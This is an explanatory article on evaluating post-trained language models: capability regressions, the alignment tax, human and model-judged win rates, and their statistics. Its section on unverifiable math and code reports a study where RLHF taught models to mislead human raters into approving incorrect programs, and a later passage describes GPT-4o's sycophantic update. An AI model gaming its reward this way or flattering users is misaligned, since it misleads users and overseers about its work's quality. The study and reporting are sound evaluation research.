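# Evaluating post-trained language models: win rates, capability regressions and hidden losses in math and code

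## What post-training changes and what it can cost

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pre-training, the initial stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, refuses some requests and reasons at length. Post-training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Every ability depends on the same weights, so training aimed at one behavior can damage another. An evaluation of post-training therefore has to measure any abilities that got worse as well as the improvements developers wanted.

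A pre-trained model continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pre-trained model from Meta, supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

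Both models had the fact. Lambert considers this normal for lighter training recipes. Much of the ability is already in the pre-trained model, and post-training brings it out. The Allen Institute for AI raised the benchmark average of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 with new post-training and almost no change to pre-training. Getting a model to show an ability it has, by prompt, format or sampling, is called elicitation. A falling score may therefore mean that the model has lost the ability or only that it now answers differently.

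### The stages of post-training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which some papers call instruction fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example responses. The model still learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), using the same training loss as in pre-training. Only the data differ, with each example now pairing a request with a good answer. Lambert credits this stage mainly with teaching the question-and-answer format.

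Preference optimization trains a model on judgements of which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use those judgements to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a single score. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the reward model and directly raises the likelihood of the preferred response relative to the other (*WildTrace*, 2026). In both methods, the training signal covers whole responses and includes examples of what to avoid, which SFT lacks.

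Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement with a program that compares a math answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of responses to each question, and each response earns credit according to how its reward compares with the others in the group. RLVR's share of training compute was small at first but has since grown. For DeepSeek R1, which made the method famous, Lambert gives figures of 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning and 2.8 million for pre-training.

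### Why one number is not enough

The target task is what developers want a training stage to improve. An untrained capability is an ability that developers did not aim to change in that stage, but that the stage may damage. Evaluators can measure both effects by comparing checkpoints, which are the model's weights saved at particular points in training. Few developers publish intermediate checkpoints, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) did in *Olmo 3*. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model went through all three stages. The last two columns below show the same reinforcement learning run at 750 and 2,300 steps.

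| Test | SFT | DPO | RLVR, 750 steps | RLVR, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled win rate) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Math improved at every step. The chat score on AlpacaEval rose by more than nine points under DPO, then lost all of that gain during reinforcement learning, even though that training included general chat. Factual recall, measured by PopQA, fell six points from its peak. Ettinger and colleagues measured a standard deviation between runs of about 0.16 points on PopQA, so chance does not explain a drop of that size. The 7-billion-parameter results have no exact counterpart to the first 750-step column, but PopQA fell by only one point there over the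 whole reinforcement learning stage. The longer run would look like a clear success to a reader who saw only AIME, but a waste of compute to one who saw only AlpacaEval.

An average across tasks can hide large differences in how much each one regresses. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on structured tasks over financial filings, using a variant of DPO plus an SFT term meant to preserve earlier behavior. Over eight random seeds, scores fell by 0.55 points on extraction, 3.52 on JSON output and 30 on a routing task. The mean loss is about 11 points, which is not close to any of the three.

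### InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is old, but it is still the best example to learn from because its developers published measurements of both the gains and the losses from post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it from GPT-3, a pre-trained model with up to 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used about 13,000 training prompts. They then ranked between four and nine responses to each of a further 33,000 prompts to train a reward model. Finally, OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the model to produce responses that the reward model scored highly.

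The main metric was a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's, with ties usually counted as half. The contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time. When GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, which includes worked examples, they still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, so the training clearly worked on its target task.

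Ouyang and colleagues also ran the models on public language benchmarks. DROP questions require some counting or comparison over a passage, while SQuADv2 questions may or may not be answerable from the passage. Both benchmarks use F1, a measure of word overlap with the expected answer. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a text. PPO-ptx, the variant called InstructGPT, includes a remedy for the losses. All scores below are for 175B models.

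| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot (accuracy) | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

On DROP with no examples in the prompt, post-training lowered GPT-3's score by 14.4 points, more than half its original value. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounted for 11.7 of those points, before any reinforcement learning. PPO-ptx, which was meant to reduce such losses, recovered about two points on DROP and scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag.

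But in the few-shot row, with four worked passages in the prompt, the SFT model matched GPT-3, so SFT cannot have destroyed the reading ability that DROP tests. The loss without these examples is likely due to answer style. The expected answers are short phrases, so a model that has learned from demonstrations to reply in sentences loses word overlap without reading any worse. PPO did lower the few-shot score, by 7.5 points, and the remedy recovered about three quarters of that loss.

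The PPO runs started from a different SFT model than the one in the table's SFT column. The model in that column had 16 passes over the demonstrations, while the one PPO started from had two passes, with 10% pre-training text mixed in. Read from left to right, the columns therefore show closely related models rather than successive checkpoints of one run.

Later experiments suggest that SFT causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two methods across tasks, sizes and model families and found that reinforcement learning reached strong target performance with much less forgetting, mainly because the model trains on its own outputs. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the amount of forgetting followed the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved, regardless of the training method. InstructGPT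 fits this pattern only partly, because its performance on SQuADv2 and translation fell far more under PPO than under SFT. Developers therefore cannot assume that the reinforcement learning stage will preserve a model's capabilities.

### The PPO-ptx objective

The remedy was to keep some pre-training going during reinforcement learning. Training maximizes

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi^{RL}_\phi}}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{RL}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}_\phi(x)\right]$$

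Here $\pi^{RL}_\phi$ is the model in training, with weights $\phi$, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is the frozen SFT model it began as.

- The term $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. It pushes toward responses that labelers would prefer.
- The term with $\beta$ is a penalty for drifting. The logarithm is positive when a response has become more likely than it was under the SFT model, and its average is the KL divergence between the two. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02.
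- The term with $\gamma$ rewards the model for still giving high probability to ordinary text from GPT-3's pre-training data. They set $\gamma$ to 27.8. With $\gamma$ at zero, the objective is plain PPO.

A stronger drift penalty did not do the same job as the pre-training text. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times the default, on the 1.3B model, the losses on DROP and SQuADv2 remained and the reward dropped sharply. They measured drift from the original GPT-3 in that test, so using the SFT model as the anchor did not cause the failure. Adding the pre-training text did, however, double training time.

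*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) used the same idea, adding a modest amount of pre-training text to reinforcement learning for reasoning. There was still a trade-off, as the model retained more of its general ability but usually performed worse at reasoning.

### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues called their losses an "alignment tax", meaning the loss of capability caused by training a model to be helpful, harmless or preferred. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had brought the term into the measurement of language models in an Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In AI safety writing, the term often also covers extra developer time and compute, as LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*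 explains.

Askell and colleagues tested whether a mild intervention reduces capability. They compared scores with and without a 4,600-word prompt of model conversations before each problem. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made the smaller models do significantly worse, while the 13B and 52B models did better. The larger models' results were encouraging, but a prompt doesn't change the weights, and they warn that heavier interventions could still reduce capability. InstructGPT showed such a reduction a few months later.

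Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid the alignment tax because, besides lowering product quality, it gives people an incentive to use unaligned models that are better at useful work. A technique with a high tax may never be adopted.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) turns the term into a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{tax}=\Phi(\theta_{pre};D_{eval})-\Phi(\theta_{safe};D_{eval})$$

The tax is the score $\Phi$ of the pre-trained weights on a general test suite, minus the score of the weights after safety training. It depends heavily on which tests the suite includes. For PPO-ptx, the tax is 12.3 points on zero-shot DROP and minus 2.6 points on HellaSwag.

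Alignment training does not always reduce capability. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) replaced 5% of a reinforcement learning data mix with alignment-focused data and compared the result with a baseline that had the same compute. The aligned model scored higher on graduate-level science questions (0.762 against 0.715), competition math (0.710 against 0.662) and the software engineering test SWE-Bench Pro (0.305 against 0.234). Because both models went through the rest of the training, the comparison shows only the effect of the alignment data.

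### Silent regressions and the order of work

A regression is a drop in a capability after a change to the model. It is silent if the metrics used to approve the model do not show it. InstructGPT would have had a silent regression if OpenAI had relied on its win rate. Labelers liked the versions trained with and without the pre-training term about equally, but the two versions' SQuADv2 scores differed by 16 points.

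A model can get worse at a task with little effect on its win rate if few of the test prompts involve that task. Answering questions from a supplied text made up 2.6% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorized. If the test prompts had the same mix, a model could lose all of those comparisons and its win rate would fall by at most 2.6 points, less than the ± 3 on the headline figure. Similarly, some later models got worse at math and code even though people liked them better.

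Catching such losses takes five steps. Following them in order saves work, because there is no point in looking for the cause of a drop that is only noise.

1. Compare the new checkpoint with the old one on the target task. For open-ended responses this usually means a win rate, with people as judges or with a judge model, a language model that compares or grades responses in a person's place.
2. Test the rest. A regression suite is a fixed set of tests that developers run before and after each change. For math and code it may report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.
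3. Check the statistics. Ettinger and colleagues found a standard deviation between runs of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a science test, and 0.2 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, so a one-point drop means little on GPQA and a good deal on MMLU. Flips, the items that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between checkpoints, show how much movement lies under an average.
4. Find the cause. The drop may come from lost ability, from a changed answer format or from a fault in the test. On DROP, a few worked examples lifted the SFT model from 15.8 to 35.9.
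5. Decide whether to release, retrain or repair. The standard for this is a non-inferiority margin, the largest drop the developers will accept. They have to fix it before they run the test, because once the scores are in it is too easy to pick a margin that the favored model happens to meet.

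## Measuring a win rate with human raters

To measure a win rate with people, developers show raters two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Raters are more consistent when they compare responses than when they score them one at a time. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two methods on aesthetic judgements. The correlation between each rater's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs, and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. Raters also differ in how they use a scale. On a five-point scale, one rater's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65.

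### Setting up the comparison

Developers should start by drawing prompts at random from real use and removing any that the model saw in training. A win rate is an average over prompts, so it depends heavily on the mix. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on small sets of user prompts from different topics, using a model as judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming but 53.3% on film recommendations. A developer who picks the prompts by hand could get almost any win rate between those two.

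The choice of baseline depends on what the developer wants to know. Comparing with the previous checkpoint shows whether the latest training stage helped, comparing with the released model shows whether an update is worth shipping, and comparing with a competitor's model shows how the product ranks against it. Raters should judge the baseline's responses in the same round as the new ones, because their standards change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million blind votes on pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, but in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. Last year's approval score is therefore a poor baseline, though a side-by-side preference stays much more reliable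 over time.

Next, developers fix the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. These include temperature (how random the choice is) and top-p (how many unlikely tokens to exclude). *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a platform where people compare code from two models, used a default temperature of 0.7 and a default top-p of 0.95. It showed the two responses only when both were ready, since users might otherwise favor the faster model. Nobody should regenerate a response because it looks bad.

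Software should randomize which response appears first, separately for each pair, and hide which model wrote each one. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) also hid automated scores and other raters' judgements. Responses can still reveal a model by naming it, so Chiang and colleagues used keywords to filter out such conversations.

The instructions should have raters judge correctness and helpfulness separately. In *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), one response was rated "somewhat useful" despite multiple critical errors, because it had the structure of a correct proof and cited the right theorem. *RMA* (2026) gave mathematicians a strict definition of a correct proof as one that establishes the requested result with no substantive error or unresolved gap. It also let them mark a proof inconclusive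 or decline a problem outside their field, which is better than making them guess.

Developers need to decide how to handle ties before they see any votes. They can count a tie as half a win, drop it, or use a statistical model with a separate probability for ties. Some raters choose ties much more often than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual rates ranged from 0% to 25.7% of pairs. Tie rates also depend on the question. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found ties in 10% of overall verdicts but 65% of verdicts on trust, ethics and safety. If raters can also vote "both are bad", developers should report the share of those votes separately, so that two wrong answers to a math problem aren't counted the same as two right ones.

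Some votes will be careless. *RSI Arena* (2026), a small arena that ran for four days at a conference and online, discarded votes from people who had not had time to read both answers. After this and other filtering, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, but passing such an easy test does not show that someone can spot a subtle error. Evaluators have to set exclusion rules, like the rule for ties, before they see the results.

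### Who should rate

Crowd workers are cheap and available in large numbers, but they can agree with each other while measuring something different from what experts measure. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) examined ratings of summaries. A crowd worker's ratings correlated at about 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four workers, but the crowd's overall ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.068.

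Adding raters will not fix a mistake that most of them make. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when the typical rater is usually wrong, a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong. If five raters each have an independent 60% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong 68% of the time.

Expert raters do better, but developers should test for expertise instead of asking raters whether they have it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" was singular or plural. Crowd workers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5%, about the same as the other crowd workers (69.0%), while local students with expertise in English scored 80.8%. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), a study of math answers, recruited only undergraduates who had passed a placement test.

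Users have an advantage over both groups because they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted, but they rarely check facts. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to re-rate 160 comparisons that users had voted on, spending three to five minutes on each and checking claims with a search engine. Users agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The users gave GPT-4 Turbo a win rate of 81.2% over Llama 2 13B, while the two experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%.

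Errors like these pull a win rate toward 50% if they are equally likely to favor either model. Suppose the new model is truly better on a share $p$ of prompts, and raters pick the better response with probability $a$. The measured win rate is then

$$\tfrac12+(2a-1)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

With $p$ at 70% and $a$ at 80%, raters would report a win rate of 62%. Users or trained crowd workers are good enough for a general chat product if developers remember that the true gap may be larger than the reported one. Developers need expert raters for specialist work.

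### How often raters agree

Even experts disagree, especially when there is no correct answer. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), two graders using the same rubric gave math solutions the same mark 82.0% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of responses, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. For emotional conversations, three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026) agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time.

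Those percentages look better than they are, since two people who choose at random between two responses will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck alone. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The three pairs of raters in *AttuneBench* had kappas of −0.02, 0.21 and 0.23, so one pair agreed no more than chance. For the research reports, a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.428 overall, 0.503 on law and regulation, and 0.348 on the arts.

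Kappa can instead be misleadingly low when nearly every item gets the same label. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was zero because the first annotator never used the other label. Developers should report both kappa and the percentage of agreement.

### Math and code that raters cannot check

Raters are least reliable when a response looks right and they can't quickly verify it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave ten engineering and computer science students up to ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Although the students knew Python and could write tests and run the code, they were wrong about 31.3% of programs from the model before RLHF and 45.7% of programs from the model after it, which is not much better than guessing.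 Their approval of the programs rose by 14.3 points, while the number of correct programs barely increased.

These errors favored the newer checkpoint instead of just pulling the result toward 50%. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and programs earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, a rule meant to imitate hurried raters. But raters in a pilot study did work this way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. A win rate from such raters could rise while the code stayed the same or got worse.

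Judging code without running it is even harder, so Zhuo and colleagues let users run each program and interact with the result. They excluded from their ranking any conversation in which nobody ran the code.

If a math problem has a known answer or a program has good tests, developers should use those to measure correctness and ask raters only about qualities like clarity. Otherwise, they need experts with enough time, and some way to measure how many errors those experts miss. One way is to plant errors in correct solutions, as *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) did with school math problems.

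### Calculating the win rate

Suppose raters compare a new checkpoint with the old one on 500 prompts, and the new one wins 280 times, loses 170 times and ties 50 times. Counting each tie as half a win gives

$$\hat p=\frac{280+0.5\times 50}{500}=0.610.$$

The standard error measures how much this figure would vary with another random sample of prompts. Each prompt scores 1, 0.5 or 0, and the average of the squared scores is $(280+50\times0.25)/500=0.585$. The variance is that average minus the square of the mean:

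$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.585-0.610^2}{500}}\approx0.0206$$

The standard error is about 2.1 points, so the 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about 57% to 65%. Since 50% is well outside this interval, raters prefer the new checkpoint.

Developers often convert a win rate to an Elo gap, a difference on the rating scale used in chess:

$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.610}{0.390}\approx78$$

The ends of the interval correspond to gaps of about 49 and 108 Elo points. If the developers dropped the ties, the win rate would be 280 out of 450, or 62.2%, and the gap would be 87 points. Changing the tie rule moves the gap by nine points, so a win rate reported without its tie rule is hard to compare with other win rates.

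If three people judge the responses to each prompt, there are 1,500 votes but still only 500 prompts. Developers should average the votes on each prompt before calculating the standard error, or the interval will be too narrow. The interval also does not account for bias, so it would be just as narrow if all the raters preferred the same wrong answers.

### How many comparisons a small difference needs

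Most updates produce small gains, and small gains take a lot of votes to detect. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the true win rate and 50%. Without ties, each vote has a variance of about 0.25. A two-sided test at the 5% level needs the result to lie 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To get there 80% of the time (a power of 80%), the true win rate has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors out. So $\delta=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which gives

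$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{\delta^2}=\frac{1.96}{\delta^2}.$$

For a win rate of 52%, $\delta$ is 0.02 and $n$ is about 4,900. Halving the difference means four times as many comparisons.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |

With 500 comparisons, a developer has an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of about 56%, and will usually miss one much closer to 50%. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, argues that many inconclusive evaluations are too small and do not show that two models are equal. In the *BigCodeArena* data, 41% of model comparisons had win rates within ten points of 50%.

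Lee suggests estimating $\delta$ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes and using it to calculate the sample size. This is risky because a pilot of 50 votes has a standard error of about seven points, so a result of 56% is compatible with a true win rate below 50%. It is safer to calculate the sample size from the smallest improvement worth shipping.

### Ranking many models

A developer with 12 checkpoints has 66 pairs to compare. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, puts all of them on one scale. It gives each model $i$ a positive strength $s_i$ and assumes that raters choose a model with probability proportional to its strength, an assumption that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) connects to older theories of choice. Writing $s_i$ as $e^{\xi_i}$ gives

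$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_i-\xi_j)}}.$$

The odds that $i$ beats $j$ are $s_i/s_j$, so odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each case. A should then beat C at odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two directly.

To estimate the scores, developers choose the values of $\xi$ that make the observed votes most likely. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ beat $j$, with ties as half, and let $n_{ij}$ be the number of times raters compared them. The log-likelihood is

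$$L=\sum_{i<j}\left[w_{ij}\ln P_{ij}+w_{ji}\ln(1-P_{ij})\right].$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\xi_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_j w_{ij}=\sum_j n_{ij}P_{ij}.$$

At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Only differences between scores matter, so developers fix one score at zero. Multiplying the scores by $400/\ln 10$ converts them to the Elo scale, on which a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. With only two models, the calculation gives the same 78-point gap as before.

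A small dataset needs more care. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data science tasks, had 2,038 votes for 66 pairs of models, or about 31 per pair. It used a penalty that pulls extreme scores toward the middle, and computed confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means refitting the ranking model on many random resamples of the votes.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model only one score, so it cannot represent a language model that is the best at chat and the worst at math. It will place that language model somewhere in the middle.

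### What public arenas estimate

The best-known use of Bradley–Terry scores for language models is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors can also pick models by name, but only votes on anonymous models count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of how developers can game the ranking, reports that the site had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025.

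The site that Chiang and colleagues describe favors pairs of models for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. It then gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs so that the frequent pairs do not dominate. A sample ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* put Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 1,124 points and a 95% interval of 1,118 to 1,131. The next two models had 1,098 and 1,093 points, with intervals about 30 points wide, so their order could easily be reversed.

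An arena score therefore estimates how often the site's visitors would prefer a model on the prompts they type. Those visitors are not a representative sample of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. The most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied.

A model's ranking can depend on who votes. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, balanced by age, ethnicity and politics. Models' ranks changed by an average of 2.8 places between age groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

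Language may matter even more. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analyzed about 89,000 Arena votes in 116 languages. Grok 4 ranked in the top five overall but last of 52 models among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, so individual rankings are uncertain, but grouping votes by language separated the models much more clearly than grouping them at random.

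They also found that only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's site in May. They convert this to a 53% chance that the first model beats the fiftieth, but the Elo formula gives 57%. Either way, a developer choosing between two highly ranked models would learn more from comparing them on 500 of its own users' prompts than from their Arena rankings.

### Results by category

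An overall win rate can rise while math performance falls. In this invented example, raters compare each of two successive checkpoints with the same baseline on the same 500 prompts.

| Category | Prompts | Old checkpoint's win rate | New checkpoint's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 400 | 56% | 65% |
| Code | 50 | 52% | 50% |
| Math | 50 | 50% | 40% |
| All | 500 | 55% | 61% |

The new checkpoint gains 36 wins on chat and loses six on math and code, so its overall rate rises by six points.

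A win rate on 50 prompts has a standard error of about seven points, so the table does not prove that math got worse. Distinguishing a 40% win rate from 50% with 80% power takes about 200 comparisons. Developers should therefore collect extra math and code prompts, report each category with its own confidence interval, and weight the categories by their share of real use in the overall rate.

The weight given to each prompt category has to stay the same between rounds. Suppose chat makes up 60% of prompts in one round and 90% in the next, and math makes up the rest. If the win rate falls from 65% to 63% on chat and from 40% to 38% on math, the overall rate still rises from 55% to 60.5%. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

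### Live A/B tests

In an A/B test, a developer gives the new model to a random group of users and compares their behavior with that of users who still have the old one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the measures the company uses: thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. The company runs these tests on a small number of users after offline tests, safety checks and hands-on testing by experts.

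A/B tests cover things that side-by-side rating usually leaves out, such as long conversations, speed and whether people come back. But when each user sees only one model, differences between users and their prompts add noise. Detecting a rise from 50% to 52% in the share of satisfied users, with 80% power, takes about 9,800 users in each group. The total, about 19,600 users, is four times the 4,900 side-by-side comparisons needed to detect a 52% win rate, although the two measures are not equivalent.

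A/B tests also expose real users to a model that may be worse, and they measure what users like, which may not be correct. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, its A/B tests looked good, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior was "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later because the model was too eager to please. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that choosing updates this way will gradually select for models that keep people using the product. The post doesn't measure this effect, but the incentive is real if usage counts toward approval.

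Side-by-side rating should come before A/B testing because it is cheaper, harms nobody and lets experts check the answers. A poor A/B result is a good reason to stop a release, but a good result is weak evidence about math and code, since users may give a thumbs up to a wrong answer without noticing the error.

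## Using a strong model as the judge

Detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 comparisons, which is slow and expensive with people but cheap with a judge model. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, report costs of $0.31 to $7.28 per 1,000 judgements for five current language models. Even the most expensive would judge all 4,900 pairs twice for about $71. But a judge model tends to repeat the same kinds of mistakes, which more judgements do not average out.

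### How to run a judge

Developers write a prompt that contains instructions, the user's question and the responses. *TrustJudge* (2025) reprints a typical prompt, in which the judge must consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and ignore the order and length of the responses. The judge must give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or C (a tie) in a fixed format that a program can read.

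*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two responses, and single-answer grading, in which it scores one response alone. Single-answer grading needs fewer calls when there are many models, but it can miss small differences, and its scores may shift if developers change the judge. Pairwise comparison is therefore the better choice for two checkpoints of a chat model.

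Either method works better on math if the prompt includes a reference answer (a known correct solution). The prompt can also include a rubric, or marking scheme, that lists what earns points. Without a reference, the judge can write its own answer before it reads the responses. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes this method, which the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark uses. The method helps only if the judge can solve the problem.

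Developers then show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues used a cautious rule, counting a win only when the judge preferred the same response both times and a tie otherwise. Finally, developers average the results over prompts, as they would with human votes.

Evaluators should also set the judge's temperature to zero and record its exact version. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. They also warn that companies sometimes update hosted models without notice, so the judge may change between the evaluation of one checkpoint and the next.

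### From MT-Bench to current benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench in 2023, with 80 multi-turn questions and GPT-4 as judge. GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other. AlpacaEval 2.0 followed, with 805 instructions and a version of GPT-4 as both baseline and judge. Arena-Hard used 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena and a fixed GPT-4 baseline. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) notes that Arena-Hard's creators found its results matched the Arena's human votes more closely than those of other common automated benchmarks.

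JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of responses, one correct and one incorrect. In 2024, GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard prompt chose correctly 56.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. When Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6%, so JudgeBench is no longer very useful for evaluating the best judges.

More recent tests cover particular kinds of work. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes CodeJudgeBench, which has good and bad responses to tasks in writing code, repairing it and writing unit tests. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) introduces LongJudgeBench because RewardBench 2, JudgeBench and similar tests mainly use short outputs. *JudgeArena* (2026) is a framework that runs several benchmarks and checks of the judge in one place, which makes results easier to reproduce.

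### Position bias

A judge with position bias favors a response because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues tested for this with pairs of very similar answers from GPT-3.5. When they swapped the order of the answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 only 24%.

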